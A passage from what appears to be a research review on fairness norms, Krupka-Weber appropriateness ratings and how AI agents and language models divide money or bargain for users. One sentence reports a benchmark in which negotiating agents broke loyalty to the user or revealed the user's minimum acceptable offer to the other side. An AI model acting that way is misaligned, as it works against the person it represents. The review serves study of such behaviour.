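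But money and norms aren't the only motives. Carpenter and Robbett (2022), in *Measuring Socially Appropriate Social Preferences*, tried to separate concern for the recipient from norm-following. They had 399 people each make 45 choices between two divisions of money. In a typical choice, the chooser could take $10.40 and leave the other person $6.00, or give them both $8.50. Another 199 people rated both options in the Krupka-Weber task.

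Carpenter and Robbett's formula for the value of an option is

u = (1 − w) × own money + w × other person's money + γN.

N is the mean rating, and w is the weight on the other person's money. This weight can differ depending on whether the chooser ends up ahead or behind. When the model left out the ratings, the average person appeared willing to give up $0.52 to raise a poorer person's payoff by $1. Including the ratings lowered that estimate to $0.32. Some of what looks like concern for the recipient therefore seems to be a wish to act appropriately.

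They then let a statistical model sort the choosers into groups with similar weights. Three groups fitted best:

| Group | Share of choosers | w when ahead | w when behind | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong altruists | 52% | 0.53 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| Norm followers | 42% | −0.08 | 0.04 | 54.3 |
| Averse to being behind | 6% | −0.51 | −1.93 | 119.1 |

A strong altruist who is ahead would pay up to about $1.13 (0.53/0.47) to give a poorer person $1, regardless of what the raters think. A norm follower would pay nothing just to give that person $1, since the estimate of −0.08 isn't reliably different from zero, but she would give up about $1 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. The third group is small, and only its dislike of being behind is well established.

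The two large groups, norm followers and strong altruists, both share often, so an agent that watched a few of Ana's choices might not be able to tell which group she belongs to. The groups would behave differently if the norm changed. For example, if people judge a 6/4 split more harshly because a language model made it, a norm follower has a reason to change her instructions to the agent, but a strong altruist has almost none.

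The groups are less distinct than their names suggest. In a second version of the experiment, a timer could cut choosers off and pick the selfish option for them, which gave them an excuse for a selfish outcome. In that version, the strong altruists also put substantial weight on norms (γ = 43.7).

Carpenter and Robbett also considered whether choosers might care only about norms but disagree about what the norm is. To check, they simulated what the raters would have done if each had always picked the option she rated as more appropriate:

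| Weight on the other person's money | Simulated from ratings | Actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| When ahead | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.34 |
| When behind | −0.29 to −0.06 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Choosers who had more than the other person were far less generous than they would have been if they had followed the ratings, while those who had less were slightly more generous. Raters thought it more appropriate for a poorer person to keep her money than to give some up for a richer one, but on average the poorer choosers were still willing to help a little. So if Ana has less than Ben, an agent that follows the ratings might give him less than she would.

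The simulation compares some people's ratings with other people's choices, and the raters weren't stating their own views. It therefore measures how far behavior differs from the perceived norm. Only the Cologne experiment collected both personal views and choices from the same people.

### Acting in person and through an agent

Using an agent adds a further step, because the principal has to say what she wants instead of doing it herself. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) tested whether this step changes the decision. The agents did exactly what the participants had specified, so any difference in the decisions must come from the participants.

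In the first experiment, 197 Americans divided 20 lottery tickets. Each participant played the ultimatum game and the *impunity game*, in which a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing but the proposer keeps her share. On average, participants offered 7.22 tickets when they programmed an agent and 6.39 when they made the offer themselves (p = 0.043). On a 10-unit scale, these averages are 3.6 and 3.2.

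They also offered about 0.9 tickets less when the other side had an agent. If the two effects are additive, they roughly cancel out when both people use agents.

In the second experiment, 198 people responded to an offer of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Those who responded directly accepted 62% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had programmed an agent in advance by deciding on every possible offer.

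A third experiment, with 300 people, suggests that the agent itself had little to do with this. Participants who had no agent but decided on every possible offer in advance accepted 46% of the low offers, compared with 45% among those with agents and 60% among those who responded to offers as they received them. De Melo and colleagues think that people who plan for every case take a broader view and rely more on norms such as fairness.

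Their last experiment fits this explanation less well. Ninety-six people played the seller of a batch of phones and negotiated with a buyer who conceded almost nothing. Of those who acted through an agent, 23% reached an agreement, compared with 44% of those who negotiated directly. Final demands averaged 484 out of a possible 760 points among those who used an agent, compared with 307 among those who negotiated directly.

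The sellers didn't know how much each deal was worth to the buyer, so they couldn't tell which deals were fair. This weakens de Melo and colleagues' interpretation of the higher demands as another sign of concern for fairness. The higher demands would also have earned the sellers more, and the examples of much better offers they saw while programming their agents may have raised their hopes. Ana might find that she has instructed her agent to be tougher than she would be and loses deals as a result.

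After their work with lottery tickets, the same researchers studied self-driving cars. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), they found that people programmed a car to act more cooperatively than they would when driving themselves. The 1,225 volunteers (a figure from USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, 2019) took part in computer experiments in which they had to choose between using the air conditioning for their own comfort and leaving it off for the sake of the environment.

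Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that programming a vehicle made participants more cooperative regardless of how much they generally valued other people's interests. The researchers attribute the increase in cooperation to a selfish short-term reward being less noticeable to someone writing a program than to someone sitting in a hot car. In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch says earlier work on human intermediaries had led the team to predict more selfishness.

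*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) also found more cooperation, in a game where a group risks a loss if its members contribute too little. But it cites an experiment by Hamman and colleagues that used a version of the dictator game in which principals could choose who divided the money for them. They tended to choose the agents who gave the least.

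### When the instructions can be vague

Choosing a stingy agent differs from typing "give 2" because the principal never has to state the selfish split. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how much this matters for cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, according to the number they reported. In one study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways. In another, 801 people took part, and those in the delegation groups could also choose to report the rolls themselves. The results were nearly the same:

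| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Picked a set of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The 15% figure partly reflects how the researchers counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. Köbis and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they compared the reported numbers. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable, but the drop from 95% to 15% exaggerates its size.

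Like de Melo's participants, the participants who wrote rules decided in advance what the machine should do in every case. De Melo's participants became more generous, but these participants became less honest than people who reported in person, so planning ahead evidently doesn't always make people behave better.

One possible reason is that a low offer takes money from another participant, whereas a false die roll takes it only from the researchers. Another is that a person who reports ten rolls herself has to lie repeatedly, but she has to write a dishonest rule only once. We can't tell from either experiment which explanation is right.

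Whether the agent was a machine or a human mattered much less. In a further study, 390 principals wrote instructions in their own words for both a human and an AI agent. They reported asking for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, with no reliable difference between the two kinds of agent. When the task was to declare income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, principals intended machines to declare 82.9% of the income and humans 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

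For Ana, the form of the settings may therefore matter more than her use of AI. If the agent asks her for an exact split, she has to look at the number she is choosing. If it offers a slider from "fair" to "best for me", or accepts "get me a good deal", she can leave the unpleasant choice of a number to the software. The only evidence for this from the dictator game is indirect. Tontrup and Sprigman's dictators gave less if they chose to involve ChatGPT.

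The instructions people give an agent may not be stable, whatever form they take. Mell, Lucas and Gratch report that people differ widely in the tactics they endorse for someone who negotiates for them, and that dealing with an artificial agent can change these views, often dramatically.

### A rule for everyone's car but not for one's own

People can also approve of a rule for machines in general without wanting it in the machine they own. The best-known example is Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's 2016 research on self-driving cars. As Niszczota and Antoniou summarise it, people agree that a car should sacrifice its driver if this would save more lives, but they wouldn't want to own such a car.

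This may look like hypocrisy, but the two attitudes are compatible. Imagine a town of 1,000 people who all drive and walk. Once a year, a car has to either sacrifice its one occupant or kill five pedestrians, and everyone is equally likely to be in any of these positions. A resident's yearly risk of death then depends on her own car and on everyone else's:

| Her own car | Other cars save the larger number | Other cars protect their occupants |
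|---|---|---|
| Saves the larger number | 1 in 1,000 | 6 in 1,000 |
| Protects its occupant | Almost 0 | 5 in 1,000 |

She is safer in a car that protects her, whatever other people drive. But if everyone buys one, each person's risk is 5 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. She could sensibly vote for a law that makes all cars save the larger number, but buy a car that protects her if there is no such law. This is consistent with the air-conditioning experiments, which compared programming a car with driving it. Someone might program her car to be more considerate than she is when driving, but still less considerate than she would like other people's cars to be.

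Dividing a fixed sum is a weaker version of this dilemma. If Ana is as likely to receive money as to divide it, she gets 5 units on average whether every agent splits equally or every agent keeps everything. Splitting equally only makes her income steadier.

Bargaining is closer to the case of the cars. Ana gains from an agent that insists on 6 of the 10 units as long as Ben's agent gives way. If both agents insist on 6, there is no deal and Ana and Ben get nothing. She could therefore want agents in general to settle for an even split but want her own to hold out for more.

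The raters in the UK and US experiments judged what an unnamed participant or a language model should do, so their answers are closer to a view of how everyone should behave than to a choice for themselves. Niszczota and Antoniou suspect, but didn't test, that a similar conflict between norms and personal choices affects delegation itself, because people may rely too much on language models even though they know about the harm to society.

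### Ratings and instructions from the same people

None of these experiments collected both Krupka-Weber ratings and instructions to an agent from the same people, and there may be no study that has. A brief search of papers since 2025 also found no experiment in which people chose an AI agent's split in a dictator or bargaining game.

Bašić and Verrina's design could be extended to AI agents by adding only one condition, in which people instruct an agent. Participants would first rate the eleven splits by society's standard and by their own. Some weeks later, half of them would divide real money themselves, and the other half would tell an agent how to divide it. Comparing the two halves would show whether people choose different splits when they use an agent, and the earlier ratings would show whether their instructions are closer to their own views or to the shared norm.

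Researchers could also vary the form of the instructions, asking some people for an exact split and giving others a slider. If the exact splits were close to people's own ratings and the slider settings were much more selfish, the slider would be a poor measure of what people think is right, though it might still accurately measure what they want for themselves.

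## Language models as raters and as dividers of money

An agent that handles money would need ratings for many more situations than researchers could pay people to judge. A restaurant bill, a shared taxi and a joint bonus may each have their own norm, and the UK experiment needed 1,153 raters for two versions of one game. Language models might be a cheap substitute for human raters, either by playing stakeholders like Ana and Ben or by predicting what people would say.

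### Simulated groups choosing a rule

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, had language models play the participants in an older experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer. In the original, 34 groups of five students chose a principle for distributing income before they knew which of five income classes they would land in. There were four principles:

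- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average income as high as possible
- maximise the average, but guarantee everyone a minimum
- maximise the average, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

The students ranked the principles, practised applying them for money, and ranked them again. Each group then had to agree unanimously on one principle, which determined its members' pay. If a group couldn't agree, chance determined the pay.

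In the simulation, Deck and colleagues told each agent to behave like a college student, and the agents' earnings were only a number in the prompt. The agents spoke in turn for a limited number of rounds and voted by secret ballot.

The agents ranked general principles and negotiated over them. They did not rate how appropriate each action was or earn a reward for giving the most common answer, so this was not a Krupka-Weber task. The individual rankings are closer to personal norms, and the group choice is a negotiated agreement.

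The main simulation used three Gemini 2.5 models from Google. Deck and colleagues then tried three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3.2, ChatGLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Omni) and three other American ones (gpt-oss-120B, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1). Separately, they varied the agents' language. The table shows how many groups chose each principle.

| Groups | Average with a minimum | Highest lowest income | Another principle | No agreement |
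|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students (34) | 23 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 (33) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Chinese models (33) | 15 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Other American models (33) | 21 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents in English (34) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents in Mandarin (34) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Agents in Spanish (34) | 17 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

A researcher who ran only the Gemini models would conclude that simulated students choose much like real ones. With the Chinese models, 14 of 33 groups gave priority to the lowest income, which only one human group did. In Spanish, almost half the simulated groups failed to agree. The human participants were Polish, Canadian and American, so the data can't show whether Spanish-speaking students would also have disagreed more.

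The Gemini groups agreed more often than the students, and the agents' individual rankings also moved closer to the group's choice. This would be a problem in a Krupka-Weber task, because copies of one model could earn the bonus by giving the model's usual answer, whether or not people share it.

### Predicting the average rating

Researchers can also ask a model directly what the average person would say. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues did this for 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They already had about 40 ratings of each scenario from a group of 555 Americans, on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

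| Model | Date of test | Average error | Participants with a larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | May 2025 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The models' predictions explained between 82% and 91% of the variation in the average ratings. That is impressive, but the comparison with people favours the models because they had to predict the average, while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose half the participants rate an action 2 and the other half rate it 8. A model that predicts 5 has no error, while every participant is off by 3, even if they all know exactly how opinion is divided. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting the shared norm anyway. A fairer test would compare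 the models with people who were also trying to predict others' answers, as raters in the Krupka-Weber task do.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 2.73 for reading in church, but the human average was 6.43, and Claude Sonnet 4 was even further off. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and prayers, while the models rated reading as if it were a distraction from the service. Because the models share errors, averaging their predictions would remove only part of the error.

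### Situations that are new or less familiar

People have written much more about behaviour in churches and at job interviews than about how an AI agent should divide a bonus, so a model that makes good predictions about the first kind of situation may not make good predictions about the second. Even the dictator game is a poor test, because the 2013 ratings were published years ago and a model may have learned them from its training text.

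GPT-4.5's average error of 0.68 is equivalent to 0.15 on the scale from −1 to 1. In the UK experiment, having a language model divide the money lowered the ratings of splits from 10/0 through 5/5 by 0.10 to 0.21, so a model could predict everyday norms as well as GPT-4.5 did and still miss this change. Some of the 0.15 is noise in the human averages, and a model that made the same error for both versions of the game would still get the difference right, but neither point is a reason to assume that a model would predict the change correctly.

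Some evidence suggests that models underestimate how much norms vary between societies. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared predictions from GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The estimates were also poor predictors of which societies were stricter, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33. Prompts in the local language raised the correlation by 0.04 to 0.12.

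The models were also too strict on average. GPT-5.4's estimates were 0.64 too low on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, or about 0.26 on the Krupka-Weber scale, which is enough to turn mild approval of a 6/4 split into mild disapproval. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. If Ana and Ben live in Algeria, their agent may judge the bill by its estimate of American norms.

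Both studies were about human behaviour. Researchers could test predictions about AI agents by asking GPT-5 to predict the UK ratings, since it came out in August 2025, before Niszczota and Antoniou published their results in January 2026. GPT-5 would need to predict that the rating of a 6/4 split falls from 0.18 to about zero when a language model divides the money. It would also have to work without web access so that it couldn't look up the answer.

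Even a perfect prediction of the mean rating would not show how much people disagree, so it would miss the difference between the two imaginary offices. Asking the same model a hundred times doesn't solve this, because how much its answers vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls their randomness and is unrelated to how much people disagree. Researchers could ask the model to predict what percentage of people would give each rating, but they would have to check those percentages against real ratings too.

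### How models divide money of their own

A model can also choose a split itself. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) had eight models play a $10 dictator game, each with ten wordings of the instructions and ten repetitions. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini, all of which now have successors. Most of the eight usually split the money equally. When they didn't, they tended to give away more than half, although Qwen 2.5 7B was more often selfish.

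The system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything, also affected the split. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little. DeepSeek's much longer system prompt made several models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, more generous. Gemini was also far more generous when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

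In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) also found that most models favour equal splits, and estimated that the models' choices show more aversion to inequality than people's typically do. Hiding the social context of the game made the models keep more for themselves.

A single word in the prompt can matter as much. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, 100 units to divide. It gave away 46.4% on average under a neutral prompt, 49.1% when the prompt called it generous, and 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish. In the October 2026 version of the paper, they also changed the split by adjusting the model's internal activity while keeping the prompt the same. A company could adjust an agent the same way, and the user would see no change in the instructions.

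These games are similar enough to the UK experiment for a rough comparison. The equal split that most models chose is also the one that raters judged most appropriate for a language model, with a mean rating of 0.58. Models that gave away £7 or £8 would have scored 0.27 or 0.18. The selfish Llama's average is close to a gift of £2, which scored −0.59.

Human dictators give away about 28% on average, according to a review that Zhang and colleagues cite. The models' splits are closer to those people rate as appropriate than to those people actually make. An agent that divided Ana's money the way these models divided theirs would often give Ben 5 of the 10 units, while the average person would give him about 3.

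### Dividing money for a user

The models in those experiments had no principal. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, from January 2026, Araujo and Uhlig compared the two situations directly in the ultimatum game. In one prompt, the model had $10 of its own to divide with a person. In another, a user had the $10 and asked, "How much should I propose and why?" The table shows the share offered to the other person, calculated from their published regression:

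| Model | Deciding for itself | Advising a user |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 100% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 57% | 53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 18% | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11% | about 0% |

The figures are approximate. The regression gives −6% for Gemma, which is impossible, so the others could easily be several points off too. But all six models offered less when the money belonged to a user, and the difference was very large for Llama 3.3. How a model divides its own money may therefore be a poor guide to how it would divide Ana's.

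In a similar case, where a language model made the offer, the US raters gave a mean rating of 0.39 to rejecting $0 and −0.41 to rejecting $8. They would probably sympathise with someone who turned down GPT-5 mini's offer of about 30 cents, but not with someone who turned down the $8 from Llama 3.2. Neither offer is good for the user, because the first is likely to be rejected and the second leaves her with less than $2.

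Products that people use seem less extreme. In *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, Gu repeated the experiment later in 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five proposed shares between 30% and 47%, about what people offer. For $10, the US raters had no strong view about rejecting offers in roughly that range.

Different instructions produced a wider spread again. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, used a script from an earlier experiment in northeast India, which points out that the smallest possible offer would earn the proposer the most if the responder cares only about money. These were the average offers in the ultimatum game:

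| Proposer | Share offered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% |
| People in the original experiment | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% |

GPT-5.1 offered nearly half despite the hint. DeepSeek-R1 offered almost nothing, although a smaller model based on it had offered about half under Araujo and Uhlig's prompt. In the dictator game, DeepSeek-R1 nearly always kept everything, the split that the UK raters liked least.

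Five of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game. This makes little sense as a strategy, since the recipient can't reject a dictator's offer. A user who wanted her agent to bargain well would want it to give more in the ultimatum game.

### From simple games to real bargaining

How a model divides money in a simple test may not predict what it does over several rounds with other players. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated models' preferences from 15 standard tests, then had the same models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. These preferences didn't consistently predict the models' choices in the games. Choices in one game were more informative about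 choices in another than the tests were. This suggests testing Ana's agent in situations that resemble its real work.

The results may also no longer hold after a company updates its model. In an April paper, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer best predicted how cooperative it was, but cooperation also changed between model generations.

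If Ben has an agent too, the result depends on both models. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining between buyers and suppliers, a Gemini model was better at securing a large share of the gains than models from OpenAI and Alibaba. Two people who give their agents the same instructions could therefore get different shares because they subscribe to different services.

An agent can also follow its instructions and still bargain badly. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tested 17 models, mostly as agents bargaining for a user who had set a limit on what to accept. Depending on the model, the agent broke a duty of loyalty to the user in 1% to 26% of negotiations, but revealed the user's limit to the other side in 2% to 80%. Suppose Ana tells her agent to aim for 6 of the 10 units and accept no less than 5. If the agent reveals that minimum, Ben has no reason to offer more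 than 5.

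## Turning ratings into instructions for an agent

Nobody seems to have used Krupka-Weber ratings to tell an AI agent how to divide money. Niszczota and Antoniou collected theirs to find out why people treat machines differently from how they treat each other. Using ratings as instructions is a proposal that would need ratings collected for the purpose and a rule for turning a list of ratings into a single split.

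### A study built for the purpose

If a company wants a default setting for agents that British adults use to divide small sums, the raters should be a representative sample of British adults, and the instructions should tell them to match the ratings of other British adults. A default for dividing bonuses at one firm would need raters from that firm.

The raters would read something like this:

> Ana has received £10. Her AI agent decides how much of it to send to Ben, a stranger. Ana keeps the rest. Neither the agent nor the company that makes it receives any of the money.

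They would then rate the eleven splits and a twelfth option, "ask Ana how to divide the money". If asking scored 0.9 and the equal split 0.6, the agent should probably ask whenever it can, regardless of how the splits compare with one another. Adding an option can change how people rate the others, as the option to take $1 did in List's game, so half of the raters should see only the eleven splits. Based on Niszczota and Antoniou's simulations, each group would need about 550 people to detect a Cohen's d of 0.2 after correcting for eleven comparisons.

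Before rating anything, participants would have to say who ends up with the £6 in a 6/4 split and whose answers determine their bonus. Anyone who got either question wrong would reread the description and try again. Researchers could then report the results with and without the people who needed several attempts.

As in the extension of Bašić and Verrina's design suggested earlier, each participant would rate the options twice, once for a £0.50 matching bonus and once by her own standard. Some weeks later, she would receive £10 and tell an agent how to divide it with a real stranger. She could name a split or tell the agent to ask her before dividing the money. Researchers could also ask the strangers to rate what they received, since an instruction that suits the participant may not suit the stranger.

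Paying two groups of 580 people for their ratings would cost at most £1,450 at the UK experiment's rates of £0.75 plus a possible £0.50 each. The £10 divisions would cost more, unless only some were paid out.

### Three rules applied to one profile

Even with perfect ratings, the agent would need a rule for choosing a split. Here are three candidates:

- *Top-rated:* choose the split with the highest mean rating.
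- *Above zero:* permit every split with a mean rating above zero.
- *Weighted:* choose the split with the highest value of βπ + γN, the formula that Krupka and Weber used to describe dictators' choices.

The table applies them to the rebuilt UK ratings of a language model that divides £10. The last column uses the 2013 weights, which are β = 0.656 for each unit of money Ana keeps and γ = 1.858 for each point of appropriateness.

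| Split (Ana/Ben) | Mean rating | Above zero? | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/0 | −0.85 | No | 4.98 |
| 9/1 | −0.75 | No | 4.51 |
| 8/2 | −0.59 | No | 4.15 |
| 7/3 | −0.33 | No | 3.98 |
| 6/4 | −0.03 | No | 3.88 |
| 5/5 | 0.58 | Yes | 4.36 |
| 4/6 | 0.40 | Yes | 3.37 |
| 3/7 | 0.27 | Yes | 2.47 |
| 2/8 | 0.18 | Yes | 1.65 |
| 1/9 | 0.13 | Yes | 0.90 |
| 0/10 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.37 |

Under the top-rated rule, the agent splits the money equally. The above-zero rule permits the equal split and everything more generous, including giving Ben all £10, so the agent still has to choose among six options. If it picks the option that leaves Ana with the most, it again splits the money equally. With the ratings for a person, the same choice would leave Ana with £6.

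Under the weighted rule, the agent keeps all £10 for Ana, because that split has a value of 0.656 × 10 + 1.858 × (−0.85) ≈ 4.98, compared with 0.656 × 5 + 1.858 × 0.58 ≈ 4.36 for the equal split. So the same ratings can lead the agent to choose either the highest-rated split or the lowest-rated one, depending on the rule.

This calculation is only an illustration. It combines ratings from British adults with weights from the American students in the 2013 experiment, and it treats a pound as a dollar. Some of the British adults may also have thought that the model kept the money.

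### How much a rating should count

The ratings don't show how much weight an agent should give them. The top-rated rule ignores Ana's money, while the above-zero rule uses her interests only to choose among the splits that raters approve of on balance. The weighted rule makes the trade-off explicit, but its γ measures how much a group of students cared about appropriateness, which may differ from how much they should have cared and from how much Ana cares.

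In the UK profile, the weighted rule favours an equal split only if moving from a very inappropriate action to a very appropriate one is worth at least £7.00 to her. The figure was $5.66 for the 2013 dictators, and Krupka and Weber got $4.95 when they pooled three experiments.

The weighted rule also makes Ana's agent either keep everything or split equally, whatever her weights, as long as she cares about both money and appropriateness. Starting from 10/0, giving up the first pound raises the rating by 0.10, the next three raise it by 0.16, 0.26 and 0.30, and the fifth raises it by 0.61. Each pound raises the rating by more than the one before, so if one pound is worth giving up, so is the next, until the split is equal.

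Other formulas do allow a compromise. Niszczota and Antoniou cite one by Fehr and Schurtenberger in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the norm. If Ana gives less than the norm of £5, the value of a split is

money kept − γ × (5 − amount given)².

With a made-up γ of 0.25, keeping £7 is worth 7 − 0.25 × 2² = 6, more than an equal split (5) or keeping everything (3.75). The formula penalises small departures from the norm only slightly, whereas people rating the language model scored 6/4 far below 5/5. The agent's builder has to choose between such formulas, and the choice can make a difference of several pounds to Ana.

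Krupka and Weber also used their formula to predict how often people choose each split. With the UK profile, the predicted probability of keeping everything is about 27%, but an agent that used the formula to always pick the split with the highest value would keep everything every time.

The problem gets worse with larger sums, because ratings can only range from −1 to 1 while money has no upper limit. If Ana has £20 to divide, splitting it equally costs her £10, which the formula values at 6.56, but the largest possible improvement in the rating is worth only 3.72. For any sum above about £11.30, the formula would favour keeping everything over an equal split, even if every rater called the first very inappropriate and the second very appropriate.

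Juan-Bartroli (2025), in *On Injunctive Norms*, avoids this by rescaling the money as well as the ratings, noting that otherwise even small increases in the stakes would make people in the model entirely selfish. But rescaling assumes that people make the same trade-off over £10 as over £10,000, and researchers would have to test that assumption.

To estimate Ana's own weights, the proposed study would need to collect a series of choices from her with different amounts of money at stake, like the 45 that Carpenter and Robbett collected from each person. If she gave her agent a single instruction, to keep everything, the formula would imply only that appropriateness is worth less than £7.00 to her.

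### Raters who know what their answers are for

In the 2013 experiment, raters' pay did not depend on what happened in the games they rated. That would change if people rated splits knowing that the results would set the rule for their own agents.

Suppose Ana is one of 25 colleagues who rate the splits. Their firm will let every agent keep £6 of £10 if the mean rating of 6/4 is above zero, and £5 otherwise. Ana expects her agent to divide £10 for her 20 times this year, so the more lenient rule is worth £20 to her. She thinks most colleagues will call 6/4 somewhat inappropriate. If she called it very appropriate instead of matching them, she would raise the mean by about 0.05, and she guesses this has a 10% chance of changing the result.

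| | Answers "somewhat inappropriate" | Answers "very appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of matching the most common answer | 80% | 5% |
| Expected bonus if this row is drawn | 40p | 2.5p |
| Expected bonus before the draw (1 row in 11) | 3.6p | 0.2p |
| Expected gain from changing the rule | £0 | £2.00 |

If she exaggerates, she loses about 3p in expected bonus and gains £2. The bonus would be too small to deter her even if this row were certain to be drawn. Since she doesn't know which row will be drawn, the firm would have to offer more than £29 for a match to make an honest rating worth more to her. If her colleagues reason the same way, "very appropriate" may become the most common answer, and the bonus would then reward exaggeration too.

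A larger sample reduces each person's influence but doesn't protect against many people exaggerating together. The UK experiment had 577 raters for the language model. If about 13 of them had switched from "somewhat inappropriate" to "very appropriate", the mean rating of the 6/4 split would have risen from −0.03 to just above zero.

The temptation disappears if Ana expects to receive as often as she divides, because she would then lose as much from the lenient rule as she gained. Another solution is to recruit raters whose own agents won't follow the rule. These precautions are still worthwhile despite the earlier finding that dictators, recipients and spectators gave similar ratings, because none of those raters could change what anyone received.

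The drawback of excluding everyone with a stake is that it can also exclude relevant knowledge. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the people most affected by a harm also tend to know most about it. Colleagues who divide bonuses every month may know things about the work that a stranger doesn't. One compromise would be to interview them about what matters, use their answers to write the descriptions, and have outsiders do the ratings.

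### Divided ratings and different descriptions

A rule based on mean ratings can hide serious disagreement. The above-zero rule permits a 7/3 split in both invented offices, although a third of the people in one office strongly disapproved of it.

Tan and colleagues discuss alternatives to counting everyone equally, including giving some people a veto or putting all the weight on whoever objects most. A veto would block 7/3 in the divided office, but in a large sample somebody objects strongly to almost anything, so it might block even the equal split. A milder version would have the agent ask Ana whenever more than, say, 15% of raters call a split very inappropriate, but that percentage can't be derived from the ratings either.

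How the division is described can also change the result. In the 2013 game, the above-zero rule would permit a 6/4 split in the giving version but forbid it in the taking version. The weighted rule would have the agent keep everything in the giving version but split equally in the taking version. A company that wanted agents to keep more for their users could describe every division as giving.

Researchers could guard against this by collecting ratings under several accurate descriptions and publishing all of them. If a 6/4 split scores above zero under some descriptions and below zero under others, the agent should ask Ana. If the descriptions differ on a fact, such as who held the money at the start, the agent should use the one that fits the situation.

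### When someone has earned the money

Most of the divisions Ana cares about are more complicated than splitting a £10 windfall. Juan-Bartroli used the Krupka-Weber task to find out how ratings change when people have worked for the money. He recruited 203 people in Toulouse, who rated transfers on a six-point scale and could earn €7 for matching the most common answer.

In one situation, either the dictator or the recipient had earned all €10 by counting zeros in tables for 30 minutes. When the recipient had done the work, raters thought the dictator should give him more than half. When the dictator had done it, they still rated the equal split highest, much as they would for unearned money.

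In another situation, both had worked, and the dictator had contributed €8 and the recipient €2. Some raters were told that the dictator had worked harder, and others that the two had worked equally hard but the dictator had received a higher rate of pay. The equal split again scored highest in both cases, although giving only €2 was rated significantly more acceptable when the dictator had worked harder.

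So if an agent used the top-rated rule, Ana would give Ben more than half when he did the work, but still give him half when she did it. Ana might reasonably object. The raters may have thought that the person dividing the money should be careful not to favour herself, but an agent that follows a fixed rule for everyone isn't under the same suspicion.

It would save a lot of surveys if researchers could calculate what people consider appropriate. Juan-Bartroli proposes a theory that does this. It assumes that people judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, without knowing which role they would have. For a dictator game in which people work for the money, it predicts that the most appropriate transfer is

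half the money + (recipient's cost of effort − dictator's cost of effort)/2,

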